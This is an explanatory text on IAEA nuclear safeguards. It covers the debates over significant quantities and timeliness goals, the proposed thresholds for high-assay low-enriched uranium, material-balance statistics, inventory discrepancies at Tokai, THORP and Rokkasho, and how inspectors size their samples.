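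The IAEA therefore split its inspection goal for each facility into two components. To meet the quantity component, inspectors must do enough to conclude that nobody has diverted a significant quantity over the whole balance period and that the facility has not secretly produced or separated direct-use material. To meet the timeliness component, they must visit often enough during the year to conclude that there has been no abrupt diversion.

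### Are the quantities too large?

In August 1994 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental organisation, called on the IAEA to cut its thresholds for direct-use material to about an eighth of their existing values. Cochran and Paine, who worked there, proposed 1 kg for plutonium and uranium-233, and 3 kg for the uranium-235 in high enriched uranium.

Cochran and Paine drew their main evidence from the history of American weapons. The Nagasaki bomb exploded with the force of about 20,000 tonnes of TNT. They estimated that the same design with 3 kg of plutonium, about half as much, would still have exploded with the force of 1,000 tonnes. The United States tested devices with even less plutonium in 1951. By the 1990s it allowed its own experts to acknowledge that 4 kg was enough for a weapon.

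They also thought that the threshold should not have been raised to allow for losses. A state can recover much of its scrap, and it can take material from several places. If three plants each lost 3 kg of plutonium, each loss would be well below the 8 kg threshold, but the state would have 9 kg. They thought a careful inspectorate would set the threshold below one bomb's worth to leave a margin.

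The IAEA, in a defence quoted by Cochran and Paine, said the figures describe a first device made by a state without nuclear weapons. It accepted that the "highly sophisticated techniques" of the nuclear-weapon states could reduce the amount needed, but set these aside as special cases. Cochran and Paine replied that American designers had known the techniques since the late 1940s and early 1950s, and that much information about them had since become public.

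The critics have the stronger argument about how little plutonium a bomb needs. Other authorities also use lower figures than the IAEA does. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission applies its strictest security and accounting rules to anyone who holds 2 kg of plutonium or 5 kg of uranium-235 in high enriched uranium. According to Moore's *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (2025), the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg as its significant quantity for plutonium.

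Moore nevertheless warns against treating the IAEA's figure as the minimum for a bomb, because the agency uses it to determine how much inspection a facility needs. Moore estimates that halving the figure for plutonium would require the IAEA to inspect about twice as often. The agency is chronically short of money, so any change becomes a political dispute over who pays. The estimate seems to fit a plant that separates plutonium at a steady rate better than it fits a storage site. At a storage site, the time between visits depends on the conversion time, which would not change, but inspectors would have to check more containers on each visit. A lower threshold would cost more in both cases, and Cochran and Paine acknowledge that some plants could not measure their material well enough to meet even the existing one.

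So 8 kg is a planning value for inspections and was never a design limit for a bomb. This explains why the IAEA has kept it, but it does not answer the criticism. Inspectors who plan to detect the loss of 8 kg are less likely to detect the loss of 4 kg, which may be enough for a bomb. Moore accepts that this is arguably a gap in the system, though a state that took 4 kg could not be sure that inspectors would miss it.

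### Are the deadlines too long?

Cochran accepted the estimate that a state could turn metal into bomb parts in seven to ten days, and checked it against the Hiroshima bomb. From the dates when the last of the uranium was produced and when the finished parts left for the Pacific, Cochran inferred that the Los Alamos laboratory must have made the final parts in nine days or less.

The timeliness goal for the same material is a month, even though a state as well prepared as the IAEA assumes could finish the parts about three weeks before the inspectors were due. For irradiated fuel and low enriched uranium, the goals do match the upper end of the conversion times. Cochran wanted every goal to match the lower end. He added that inspections were less frequent than even the existing goals required, because of a lack of resources and resistance from member states.

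But Cochran did not think that faster inspections would solve the problem. After inspectors find a loss, the IAEA's staff have to write a report, the Board has to consider it and the UN Security Council has to decide what to do. These steps cannot be completed in ten days, or even a month, so diplomacy would be too slow to stop the work. The one-month goal is also too long to catch the work in progress. Cochran concluded that states without nuclear weapons should not be permitted to hold a significant quantity of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, run enrichment plants, or do any reprocessing, even on a small scale. Lilienthal's board had reached a similar position in 1946.

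This objection is serious, but it applies most to a state that has everything else ready. For a state that still has to build a workshop or test its explosives, detection within a month may be soon enough. The IAEA's assumptions about conversion are pessimistic and its deadline is generous, so for most states the two errors partly cancel out.

A footnote in the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) describes these deadlines, called timeliness goals, as performance targets for the agency's own work. They set how often and how intensively it needs to inspect to give assurance that material remains in peaceful use. According to the same report, the IAEA still raised a missed target with Iran, reminding it in a July 2025 letter that the goal for high enriched uranium is one month and that verification was overdue.

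For a time the IAEA published how often it met its goals. *A return to transparent safeguards reporting* (Heinonen, 2017) gives the results for 2000. Of the 276 facilities with direct-use material, the IAEA fully met the quantity goal at 88% and partly met it at another 7%. It fully met the timeliness goal at 85%. The timeliness goal counted as partly met only if inspectors did the required work in more than 70% of the intervals in which a significant quantity was present, and stayed within limits on how late they could be with inventories and unexplained anomalies.

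Missing an inspection goal was not in itself evidence that a state had diverted material. The secretariat looked for the reason and, where necessary, asked the state to correct the problem, sometimes by installing a sturdier instrument. Heinonen, who once ran the IAEA's safeguards department, complains that the agency has since stopped reporting these results. Its report for 2010 had less detail, and the one for 2015 had no figures on whether it had met its goals. This weakens the defence of the thresholds as planning values, because outsiders can no longer check how well inspections meet their goals.

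### The dispute over uranium just under 20%

The most active dispute about the thresholds is over high-assay low-enriched uranium, or HALEU, which is enriched to between 10% and 20%. Many designers of new reactors want to use it, usually at 19.75%. Because HALEU is enriched to less than 20%, the IAEA counts it as indirect-use material, with a significant quantity of 75 kg of uranium-235 and a timeliness goal of one year.

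Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024) argued in *Science* that a state could make a bomb from uranium enriched to 19.75% without enriching it further. Using a formula from the wartime bomb project and unclassified data, they estimated that between several hundred and about 1,000 kg of this uranium could produce an explosion at least as large as the one at Hiroshima. Some new reactor designs would hold that much in a single reactor. They put the practical lower limit for a weapon at about 12% enrichment.

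The origin of the 20% line, as Kemp and colleagues describe it, is also awkward for those who defend the line. In 1954, after studies at Los Alamos, the US Atomic Energy Commission concluded that uranium enriched to less than 10% could not be used in weapons in any quantity, but that uranium enriched to between 10% and 20% could be if there was enough of it. The commission therefore allowed exports up to 20% but limited the amounts. Later American security rules exempted everything below 20%, whatever the quantity. Kemp and colleagues could not establish why, because the details remain classified. They suggest that the lack of a quantity limit mattered little while only research reactors used such fuel, in small amounts.

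The argument made by Kemp and colleagues is a stronger objection to the one-year detection goal than to the 75 kg quantity. At 19.75% enrichment, about 380 kg of uranium contains 75 kg of uranium-235, and that amount is already within the range they think would be enough for a bomb. But the one-year goal assumes that a state would first have to enrich the material. If it could use the uranium as it is, the conversion time would be days or weeks, and an annual check would come much too late. Kemp and colleagues wanted American weapons laboratories to review the question, and proposed limiting power reactor fuel to 10% to 12% enrichment. If reactors kept using higher enrichments, Kemp and colleagues wanted the strictest level of physical protection for quantities large enough for a weapon.

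Nuclear engineers objected to the proposal. Cosgrove and Read (2024), in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*, found the argument unconvincing in several respects and wanted governments to set the limit by weighing the risks against the benefits of the reactors that a lower limit would hinder. The American Nuclear Society (2024), which represents more than 10,000 professionals, called the proposed limit ill considered in an open letter to *Science* and pointed out that states had agreed on the existing definitions through the IAEA. That agreement is a good reason for one country not to change the limit alone, but it has no bearing on whether the material would explode.

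Jill Hruby, head of the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's warheads, replied to the article in a letter that the agency republished as NNSA (2025). IPFM's *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025) reported that she was "finalizing plans" to commission a National Academies report on the proliferation risks of HALEU. The letter named the type of reactor and the fuel's quantity, form and enrichment as important factors, which a single enrichment percentage could not all reflect.

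The IAEA does not seem to have formally revised its own values as a result in 2025 or 2026. *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium* (Lyman, 2025) comes closest to a new threshold. It proposes an amount of HALEU above which the strictest protection against theft would apply, but this would not change the IAEA's inspection goals. In November 2025, Lyman's article *Declassified cable reinforces proliferation concerns about high-assay low-enriched uranium fuel* discussed a newly declassified American document, almost fifty years old, that helps explain what he called the "murky origins" of the IAEA's system. The article also called for an international review of reactors that need HALEU.

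### What an agreed number settles

Disagreements about these thresholds fall within fairly narrow limits. For plutonium, the proposals and rules range from 1 kg to 8 kg. Nobody suggests 10 grams, which is far too little for any known weapon, or a tonne, which is enough for more than a hundred weapons. The enrichment dispute covers the range from 10% to 20%. Ordinary power reactor fuel is not in dispute, because it cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction.

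The IAEA's choice of a number within those physical limits depends on how skilled a bomb maker it assumes, how much inspection governments will pay for and how much risk they will accept. These are political questions on which reasonable people disagree. The IAEA's answers aren't binding, since its glossary has no legal status.

The IAEA decided in advance, and for every state, how much material matters and how quickly its loss must be detected. Because its threshold for plutonium is 8 kg, inspectors who find 9 kg missing can treat the loss as serious without forming an opinion about the government. Otherwise, they would have to ask after each loss whether the state was dangerous. The government's friends may still dispute the measurement or offer an innocent explanation. But they will find it harder to argue that 9 kg is too little to worry about, because the IAEA published its figure long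 before anyone knew whose plutonium would be missing.

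## How the material balance works and how large its errors are

Inspectors report that 9 kg of plutonium is missing when a plant's staff can find and measure 9 kg less than its books show. The inspectors have rarely seen anyone take it, and the recorded and measured amounts both contain errors, which at some plants are much larger than 9 kg.

### One accounting period

The comparison covers one material balance area at a time. An area may be a small laboratory or one stage of a large plant, as long as the operator can measure everything that crosses its boundary. A state can also ask for a special area around a process step that involves trade secrets, so that inspectors check only what goes in and out.

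An accounting period begins and ends with a physical inventory, in which the operator measures all the material in the area. In between, the staff record everything that enters or leaves. Suppose a plant that makes plutonium fuel starts the year with 100.0 kg of plutonium, receives 800.0 kg and ships 790.0 kg. According to the books, 110.0 kg should remain. The staff measure what is there and find 108.5 kg. The difference is the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

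MUF = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory

MUF = 100.0 + 800.0 − 790.0 − 108.5 = 1.5 kg

A positive MUF is an apparent loss and a negative one is an apparent gain. The measured 108.5 kg then becomes the opening inventory for the next period, so last year's shortage no longer appears in this year's balance. Checking whether small losses are accumulating requires adding the MUFs from several periods, and the IAEA calls that total the cumulative MUF.

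Here, "receipts" means every known increase in material, and "shipments" means every known decrease. The operator also subtracts the calculated amount of plutonium lost as plutonium-241 decays into americium, and the measured or estimated amount in waste.

A related figure, the shipper/receiver difference, is the amount the sender declares minus the amount the receiver measures when material moves between areas. If the sender declares 100 kg in a drum and the receiver measures 95 kg, the difference is 5 kg. For spent fuel sent to a reprocessing plant, the sender's plutonium figure is usually calculated from how long and how hard the reactor ran, and the plant measures the plutonium after dissolving the fuel.

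### Why MUF is rarely zero

In a store of sealed items, MUF should be zero. If the books list 50 cans and an inspector counts 49, either a can is missing or a clerk has made a mistake, and someone has to find out which. The count has no margin of error, but it relies on an earlier measurement of what each can contains and on the seals that show nobody has opened it.

Plants that handle powders and liquids can't count their material this way. At a reprocessing plant, the first accurate measurement comes when the dissolved fuel reaches a special tank. The staff work out how much liquid the tank holds and multiply that by the plutonium concentration measured in a small sample. An error in either figure carries over into the result.

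Some of these errors are random and partly cancel out over many batches. Others are systematic, as when an instrument always reads half a percent too high, and taking more readings with the same instrument does not reduce them. Ehinger and Johnson (2009), in *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards*, describe a systematic error that engineers caught just in time at Rokkasho, Japan's large reprocessing plant. Air bubbles were collecting under metal sheaths inside the input tank and causing false pressure readings. The operator had to cut the sheaths away, at great cost. At a smaller German plant, the IAEA discovered that the operator was filtering samples before analysing them, so the analysis missed the plutonium in undissolved specks of fuel.

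Material also stays behind in the equipment. Powder sticks to surfaces and settles in cracks, and liquid remains in pipes, pumps and evaporators where no instrument can measure it directly. The operator has to estimate these amounts from the flow and the design of the equipment. Rokkasho's operator built scale models of its extraction columns and plutonium evaporator to work out how to make these estimates.

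Plutonium in waste is even harder to measure. When a plant chops up and dissolves spent fuel, the empty metal tubes retain a little plutonium. One way to estimate the amount is to count the neutrons from curium, another element in the fuel, and assume that the ratio of plutonium to curium is the same in the tubes as in the dissolved fuel. Ehinger and Johnson report continuing discussion about whether this assumption holds.

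Such errors produce gains as well as losses. In 2005 the reprocessing plant at Tokai, north of Tokyo, had 0.6 kg more plutonium than its books showed, according to *Japan's Plutonium Inventory for 2005* by the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center (CNIC), a Japanese group critical of nuclear power. According to CNIC's *Japan's Separated Plutonium Inventory (as at 2004)*, Japan recorded an apparent gain of 11.8 kg in 2004, mostly because staff could at last measure old material stuck inside fuel-making equipment and put it back in the accounts.

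### How large a loss stands out

Whether a MUF of 1.5 kg matters depends on how much the figure would vary by chance. If staff could repeat the year's measurements many times with nothing missing, the results would scatter around zero. The standard deviation of MUF measures this spread. About two thirds of the results would fall within one standard deviation of zero, and about 95% within two.

Analysts find the standard deviation of MUF by combining the errors in all four terms of the balance. If the errors are independent, it is the square root of the sum of their squares. Suppose the fuel plant's receipts and shipments each have a standard error of 2.4 kg, and each inventory has one of 0.5 kg. The standard deviation is then about 3.5 kg, nearly all of it from the receipts and shipments. The IAEA expects an error of about 0.5% from plants of this kind, which would be 4 kg here. The 1.5 kg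 is unremarkable because it is smaller than both figures.

An inspector must decide in advance how large a MUF will trigger an alarm. A lower threshold catches more real losses but also produces more false alarms. In the 1970s, the IAEA's advisers settled on a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 90% to 95% chance of detection, according to *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005).

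The smallest loss that meets both targets follows from the shape of the normal distribution, the bell curve. Only 5% of the results from an honest plant will be more than 1.645 standard deviations above zero, so the alarm level goes there. If some plutonium really is missing, the results scatter around the amount of the loss instead of around zero. A loss exactly at the alarm level would therefore go unnoticed half the time. For 95% of the results to be above the alarm level, the loss has to be another 1.645 standard deviations higher:

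Smallest reliably detected loss = 1.645 + 1.645 = 3.29 standard deviations

To detect a loss of 8 kg, the IAEA's significant quantity for plutonium, a plant therefore needs a standard deviation of no more than 8 ÷ 3.29, or about 2.4 kg. The fuel plant in the example has a standard deviation of 3.5 kg, so it would miss an 8 kg loss about one year in four.

The same arithmetic gives the most plutonium a plant can handle while a loss of 8 kg can still be distinguished from measurement error. The percentages below are the IAEA's expected errors for closing a balance, and the amounts are calculated from the 2.4 kg limit.

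| Type of facility | Expected error | Most plutonium per balance if an 8 kg loss is to stand out |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium fuel fabrication | 0.5% | About 490 kg |
| Plutonium reprocessing | 1% | About 240 kg |
| Separate scrap store | 4% | About 60 kg |
| Separate waste store | 25% | About 10 kg |

### The problem of large plants

A large reprocessing plant handles far more than 240 kg. Rokkasho was designed for 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, which would contain roughly 8,000 kg of plutonium. With a 1% error, the standard deviation of a yearly balance is 80 kg, and the smallest loss inspectors could reliably detect is about 263 kg, or 33 significant quantities. In 1990, Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made a similar calculation for Rokkasho and got 246 kg. Lyman later revisited that calculation.

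At such a plant, a yearly balance is almost useless for detecting the removal of a single significant quantity. The chance of an alarm is 5% if nobody takes anything and about 6% if someone takes 8 kg.

Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, argued that the IAEA should accept more false alarms, as airport passengers had done since the attacks of September 2001. That could work at the small fuel plant, where the operator could catch 95% of 8 kg losses by lowering the alarm level, with a false alarm about one year in four. At the large reprocessing plant, the same detection probability would mean a false alarm in about 94% of years without a diversion, and people would ignore the alarms.

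The IAEA used to acknowledge this openly by setting a separate, looser goal for such plants, based on what the available measurements could detect. Lyman found no mention of that goal in the inspection criteria issued in 1991 or in the 2001 glossary. Some people described its removal as a tightening of standards, but it did not make any measurement more accurate, and Lyman suspected that the goal was removed to hide an embarrassment.

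The most promising remedy is to close the balance more often. If the large plant did so every 11 days, about 240 kg of plutonium would pass through in each period. The standard deviation would fall to about 2.4 kg, and a sudden loss of 8 kg would be detectable. Miller thought weekly balances could achieve this. But Lyman points out that a full physical inventory, including cleaning out the equipment, takes about a week, so the staff would do little else. In practice, they have to measure or estimate the plutonium while it is still moving through the process, which is called near-real-time accountancy. The error in that estimate enters every balance, however short the period.

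Frequent tests also produce more false alarms. With 33 balances a year and a 5% false alarm rate for each, a plant with no missing material would have a better than 80% chance of at least one false alarm a year. To reduce that chance to 5%, inspectors would have to raise the alarm threshold, and the smallest sudden loss they could reliably detect would rise to about 11 kg.

Slow theft is harder to detect. Someone who took 8 kg over the year would remove only about 240 grams per balance, a tenth of a standard deviation. Analysts can look for this by adding up successive results. If the errors in the 33 balances were independent, the yearly total would have a standard deviation of about 14 kg. The smallest loss they could reliably find would then be about 46 kg, down from 263 kg but still nearly six significant quantities. If the same badly calibrated instrument caused all the errors, the standard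 deviation would be 80 kg again, and the extra balances would not help detect slow theft.

Better instruments reduce the errors themselves, which helps against both fast and slow theft. But the overall error would have to fall from 1% to about 0.03% for a yearly balance to reveal an 8 kg loss at a plant this size. The IAEA set its expected errors in the 1970s from operating experience, and its 2022 glossary still gives 1% for plutonium reprocessing. A well-run modern plant may do better, but a more than thirtyfold improvement seems out of reach while some of the plutonium is in waste and pipework, where nobody can measure it well.

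A large MUF therefore doesn't prove diversion, because measurement error alone can produce one at a big plant. A small MUF doesn't rule out diversion either. If someone stole 8 kg from the large plant, its yearly balance would still show zero or a gain about 46% of the time. A dishonest operator could also hide a theft by overstating the plutonium in waste. And an operator who never measures the waste, but assumes that all missing plutonium went there, will report a MUF of zero every year, whether or not any was stolen.

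### A fuel plant full of dust

Soon after the plutonium fuel plant at Tokai opened in 1988, unusually large amounts of powder were sticking to the equipment. By 1994, Lyman reports, the plant's MUF had grown to about 69 kg, more than eight significant quantities. PNC, the state-funded corporation that ran the plant, believed the plutonium was still inside the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which staff handle it through built-in gloves.

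PNC had worked with the Los Alamos laboratory on a system for measuring the powder without taking the equipment apart. The system's overall uncertainty was about 15%, or roughly 10 kg on a total of 69 kg. So even if all the missing plutonium was in the glove boxes, the measurements could not rule out the loss of a significant quantity. The IAEA wanted PNC to cut the boxes open, remove the powder and analyse it directly, but PNC resisted.

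The dispute stayed private until the Nuclear Control Institute, a Washington group, disclosed the shortage in 1994. Officials then confirmed that plutonium had built up as dust in 17 glove boxes. Nuclear Monitor's *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994) quotes a PNC spokesman as saying, "We never expected so much plutonium would remain stuck in the production line." PNC shut the plant and spent $100 million to remove the old boxes, recover the powder and install new equipment. In November 1996 it announced that the MUF was below 10 kg.

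The explanation was innocent, but establishing it took more than two years and a partial rebuilding of the plant. Until then, the balance could not show whether the plutonium was stuck in a cabinet or had been taken. The remaining MUF may still have been above 8 kg.

### A quarter-century of estimates

The neighbouring reprocessing plant had a larger discrepancy. Dawn reported that in January 2003 Japanese officials disclosed that the plant had extracted 6,890 kg of plutonium since 1977, 206 kg less than they had expected. The 206 kg shortfall was a cumulative shipper/receiver difference, not the MUF for a single period. It was nearly 3% of the expected total, or an average of about 8 kg a year.

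About two months later the government accounted for most of it. *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (The Japan Times, 2003) reports that 106 kg had gone into highly radioactive liquid waste, 29 kg had decayed, and 12 kg was probably stuck in discarded fuel tubes. That left 59 kg unexplained. The ministry said the IAEA had endorsed the findings.

The IAEA had already said in January that it remained confident nobody had diverted material from the plant, as UN News reported in *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*. It had been working with Japan on better measurements, and in 1996 the two had agreed on random sampling of the old liquid waste. But Lyman questioned how Japan had arrived at such exact figures when plutonium in waste and fuel tubes is so hard to measure.

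Lyman's doubt seems fair, though it is more about how precise the explanation is than whether it is right. Some of the "missing" plutonium may never have been in the fuel, because the calculation of how much a reactor made may have been too high. Ehinger and Johnson attribute such differences to poor reactor calculations as well as to poor control of material in the first stages of reprocessing, and studies of Tokai's records found a different bias for each type of reactor. The IAEA later changed how it evaluated these differences at Tokai so that it no longer had to depend on the reactor's figures. Still, 59 kg is more than seven significant quantities, and the balance alone is not enough to be confident that nobody took it.

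### The leak at THORP

The Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (THORP) at Sellafield in north-west England had a real loss. Staff measured dissolved fuel there by weighing two tanks that hung from the roof of a sealed cell. A pipe feeding one of the tanks cracked and eventually broke. About 83,000 litres of liquid leaked onto the cell's steel-lined floor, containing some 22 tonnes of nuclear fuel with around 160 kg of plutonium in it, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Culture clubbed*. Early estimates put the plutonium at 190 kg. By either figure, at least 20 significant quantities were no longer in the location recorded in the plant's accounts.

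The plant's accountancy may have helped cause the leak. Burrows, Phillips and Milliken (2006), in *The Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant at Sellafield*, explain that pulses of liquid stirred the contents of each tank before the staff took a sample. From 1996 the operators stirred for longer, and with the tanks only partly full, to see whether this would make the measurements more accurate. The hanging tanks swung more than their designers had intended, and the pipe broke from metal fatigue.

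The leak had begun by late August 2004, but nobody found it until 20 April 2005. The US Department of Energy's *Significant Radioactive Leak at Sellafield due to Operational Complacency* (2005) describes the warnings. In July and August 2004 the shipper/receiver difference was slightly outside its normal range, but the safeguards staff were not concerned. In March 2005 it was far outside, and they assumed someone had made a mistake in a complicated calculation. Another calculation in April confirmed that 19 tonnes of uranium had left the pipes and tanks, and managers sent a camera into the cell.

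Other warnings had failed. The gauge meant to detect liquid on the floor was giving wrong readings, and after more than 100 false alarms the operators had largely stopped investigating them. Two samples from the floor had contained uranium, but nobody acted on them. Staff at every level believed that a plant as new and well built as THORP could not leak on that scale, so they looked for errors in the paperwork.

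Accountancy eventually found the loss, which the leak detectors had missed. But it took about eight months, and the IAEA's longest timeliness goal for plutonium is three months. In 2001 the operator and the European inspectorate, Euratom, had described near-real-time accountancy at THORP as "fully operational". Lyman notes that after the leak, the operator said in its own review that the accounting system was not designed to track material in near real time. Lyman also found no sign that Euratom's inspectors, who had access to the plant's data, had noticed the loss any sooner.

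Nobody had diverted anything at THORP, and the operator pumped the liquid back into tanks. But if a thief had caused the discrepancy, the first figures would have looked much the same, and the staff would presumably have found the same reasons to doubt them.

### Published results from Rokkasho

Japan's published figures for Rokkasho look much better than the theory would suggest. In 2007, during trial operation, the plant separated 1,880 kg of plutonium and recorded an apparent loss of only 1.3 kg, or about 0.07%, according to a table from CNIC.

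This is encouraging, but one good result doesn't establish how large the errors are. With a 1% error, the standard deviation would have been about 19 kg, and a MUF close to zero would still have been quite likely. The balance also starts at the separation stage, so it leaves out the earlier stages where staff chop up the fuel, dissolve it and first measure it, which is where Tokai and THORP had problems.

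More recent figures are even less of a test. *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026), from Japan's Office for Atomic Energy Policy, gives a combined apparent loss of 3.2 kg for the Tokai and Rokkasho reprocessing plants in 2025, and an apparent gain of 0.5 kg for the Tokai fuel plant. (Its table shows losses as negative numbers, the reverse of the IAEA's convention.) Neither reprocessing plant recovered any new plutonium that year, so the result reflects how well the operators kept track of some 3,780 kg they already held. The report attributes MUF in general to measurement errors and to plutonium that sticks to equipment, but it doesn't give a standard deviation, so readers can't tell whether 3.2 kg is unusual.

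Ehinger and Johnson write that everyone involved in designing Rokkasho's safeguards had always recognised that the material balance measurements would be too insensitive to detect the loss of a significant quantity. Inspectors therefore verify the material in the process about every ten days, and the IAEA added other checks to show that the plant was running as its operator declared. The plant has more than 50 measuring and monitoring systems and about 70 cameras, but Ehinger and Johnson considered the observations of well-trained inspectors inside the plant to be the most valuable resource.

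## How inspectors check a state's accounts

Every figure in a material balance originally comes from the plant's operators, who answer to the government whose promise the IAEA is checking. A dishonest state could report a perfect balance every year. The IAEA therefore compares the reported figures with the plant's records, then measures some of the material itself.

### From the plant to Vienna

Suppose a fuel plant ships ten cans of high enriched uranium, each containing 1 kg of uranium-235, to a store. The store's staff enter the cans in their accounting records, along with the weights and laboratory results behind each figure. They also keep operating records, which show how they calibrated their instruments and took each inventory. The IAEA's *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)* (1972), the model for comprehensive safeguards agreements, requires the state to ensure that facilities keep both kinds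 of record for at least five years.

The state must also run a national system to account for and control nuclear material. The authority in charge checks how well the plants keep their accounts, sends reports to the IAEA and arranges access for its inspectors. The system is a real check on an employee who steals uranium or a clerk who misplaces a decimal point, but a much weaker check on the state that runs it. The model agreement requires the IAEA to make full use of the national system and avoid duplicating its work, but also to take independent measurements. Buechler taught that the IAEA must verify a state's information however thoroughly the state has already checked it.

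A state's first report lists all the nuclear material its agreement covers, and is due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement enters into force. After that, the state reports every change within 30 days of the end of the month in which it happened. After each physical inventory, it also sends a material balance and a list of every batch. The IAEA requires figures in grams for plutonium and enriched uranium, and in kilograms for natural uranium and thorium.

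The ten cans should therefore appear twice, as a shipment from the fuel plant and as a receipt at the store. The IAEA matches such entries and asks about any without a match. It does the same for shipments between countries, so if a state left a foreign delivery out of its accounts, the omission would usually show up unless the exporter left it out too.

But a state's reports can arrive too late to meet the IAEA's timeliness goal, which is one month for high enriched uranium. If the cans moved on 1 March, the state would have until 30 April to report it. False records can also be perfectly consistent with one another.

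### Audit and measurement

Inspectors at a plant begin with the records. They update the book inventory from the figure they established on their last visit, and check that the plant's ledger agrees with its operating records and with the state's reports to the IAEA. Operating records are a useful check because the staff keep many of them for other reasons. For example, a reactor's power and running time determine roughly how much uranium it used up and how much plutonium it produced, so its heat records should agree with its plutonium accounts.

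For the yearly inventory, the operator gives inspectors a list of every item in the area. The inspectors count the items, check the labels and choose some to measure. Weighing a can gives the mass of its contents, but the contents could be lead. Inspectors can usually check this with a radiation detector, without opening the can. Each radioactive isotope gives off gamma rays at its own set of energies, so a detector that sorts the rays by energy can identify the isotopes and estimate the enrichment.

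Inspectors count neutrons to help estimate the quantity of plutonium or uranium. A nucleus that splits releases several neutrons almost at once, so a detector that counts neutrons arriving together can tell them from stray ones. Plutonium emits enough of these neutrons by itself. For uranium, inspectors usually have to bring a neutron source to make some of the nuclei split, then count the neutrons that come out.

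Spent fuel under water gives off a blue glow called Cerenkov radiation. Inspectors can look for this glow from above the pool with a special viewer to tell real spent fuel from a dummy.

Laboratory analysis is the most accurate method and usually destroys the sample. The IAEA's laboratory at Seibersdorf in Austria can measure a sample's uranium content from portions of about 40 milligrams. But the result applies to the whole container only if the sample is representative, so inspectors watch the facility staff take the sample and can ask for a duplicate. Inspectors may also use the operator's instruments after checking the calibration against their own standards.

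Inspectors then compare their figures with the operator's. The fuel plant in the earlier example reported a closing inventory of 108.5 kg of plutonium and a MUF of 1.5 kg. If the inspectors estimated from their measurements that only 102.5 kg was there, the missing amount would be 7.5 kg, almost a significant quantity. Their estimate would also have some error, because inspectors normally measure only some items and extrapolate to the rest.

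### How many items to check

Measuring everything would take too long, so the IAEA uses a rule for the size of the sample. The version in the IAEA's glossary amounts to:

n = N × (1 − b^(1/d))

Here n is the number of items to check, rounded up; N is the number in the group; b is the accepted chance of missing a loss; and d is the number of items that must be missing to add up to one significant quantity.

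If inspectors check n out of N cans, the chance that they skip any particular can is 1 − n/N. The chance that they skip all d missing cans is about (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to b and solving for n gives the rule.

Suppose the store holds 1,000 cans, each with 1 kg of uranium-235. One significant quantity is 25 kg, so d is 25. If the IAEA accepts a 5% chance of missing the loss, b is 0.05:

n = 1,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/25)) = 1,000 × (1 − 0.887) = 113

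Inspectors who check 113 cans have a 95% chance of choosing at least one of the 25 emptied cans. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, describe the rule that gives 113 as an approximation to an exact formula. The exact formula gives 112 for this store, so inspectors who use the simpler rule check one extra can.

Inspectors need to check more items in a larger store, whereas opinion pollsters can question about as many people in a large country as in a small one. A store with 10,000 of these cans would need 1,130 checks, because the loss that matters is still 25 cans and they are harder to find among so many. Larger items also require more checks. If each can held 25 kg, a single missing can would be a significant quantity, and inspectors would have to check 950 out of 1,000.

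Norman, Krieger and Burr (2017) point out in *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* that the rule also assumes every item in the group holds the same amount. Suppose half the cans held 1.5 kg and half held 0.5 kg. The average would still be 1 kg, so the rule would still give a sample of 113 cans. But 17 of the heavier cans would be enough for a significant quantity, and the chance of choosing at least one of those 17 would be about 87%, not 95%. Inspectors reduce this problem by sorting similar items into groups and sampling each group separately.

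### Small losses from many items

The example so far assumes that the affected cans were completely emptied. If someone instead took half the uranium from each of 50 cans, inspectors would need to check only 59 cans for the same chance of choosing an affected one. If someone took a tenth from each of 250 cans, inspectors would need to check only 12. If someone took 25 grams from every can in the store, any can inspectors chose would be short.

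But it would also be much harder to recognise. A simple detector can reveal an empty can, but 25 grams is only 2.5% of the contents, and a detector with a typical error of 5% would often show a bigger difference for an untouched can. By the same arithmetic as for MUF, a measurement can reliably reveal a 2.5% shortage only if its standard error is below about 0.8%.

The IAEA divides its sample among several methods. Inspectors can make many quick checks for gross defects, where most or all of the material is missing. They can make fewer, more careful measurements for partial defects, where a noticeable share is missing, and a small number of very accurate measurements, often in a laboratory, for bias defects, where only a little is missing.

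Adding up the results can also help inspectors detect a loss. *The effectiveness of sampling plans* notes that the IAEA's plans assume a separate test for each item, in which a difference above some threshold sets off an alarm. The paper analyses what happens when inspectors also test all the differences together. If they measured 100 cans, each with an independent error of 5%, the average would have an error of only 0.5%, and a shortage of 2.5% throughout the store would be obvious. However, a systematic error would not average out and could hide the loss.

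### What the state does not know

The 95% chance of detection in the example is higher than the levels the IAEA commonly uses. The agency's glossary gives 20%, 50% and 90% as the usual low, medium and high levels, which would mean checking 9, 28 or 88 of the 1,000 cans. Even at the 20% level, if the cans stay empty and inspectors check a fresh random sample on each visit, they would have a 59% chance of choosing at least one empty can over four visits.

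The rule is public, but the state does not know which cans inspectors will choose, so anyone who empties 25 of them risks being caught. If inspectors named their 113 cans a week before they came, the state could take material from the other 887.

The IAEA normally gives at least 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection at plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched to more than 5%, and a week's notice at most others. It can also make some routine inspections with no notice. At some fuel plants the operator sends figures on recent work, often daily, to a secure electronic mailbox, and inspectors arrive at short notice on a random date. The operator has already submitted the figures by then, so it can't adjust them to suit the visit. Inspectors may also visit several plants at about the same time, so that nobody can move material from one plant to another and have it counted twice.

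All of this is meant to deter diversion as well as detect it. According to Buechler, the IAEA treats the state as the potential diverter and assumes the probability of an attempt is "small but finite".

It is hard to establish how well this deters anyone. If inspectors find nothing missing for 20 years, the government may have feared detection, or it may never have wanted a bomb. Detection also has to have consequences for the government, and inspectors don't control those.

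### Seals, cameras and continuity of knowledge

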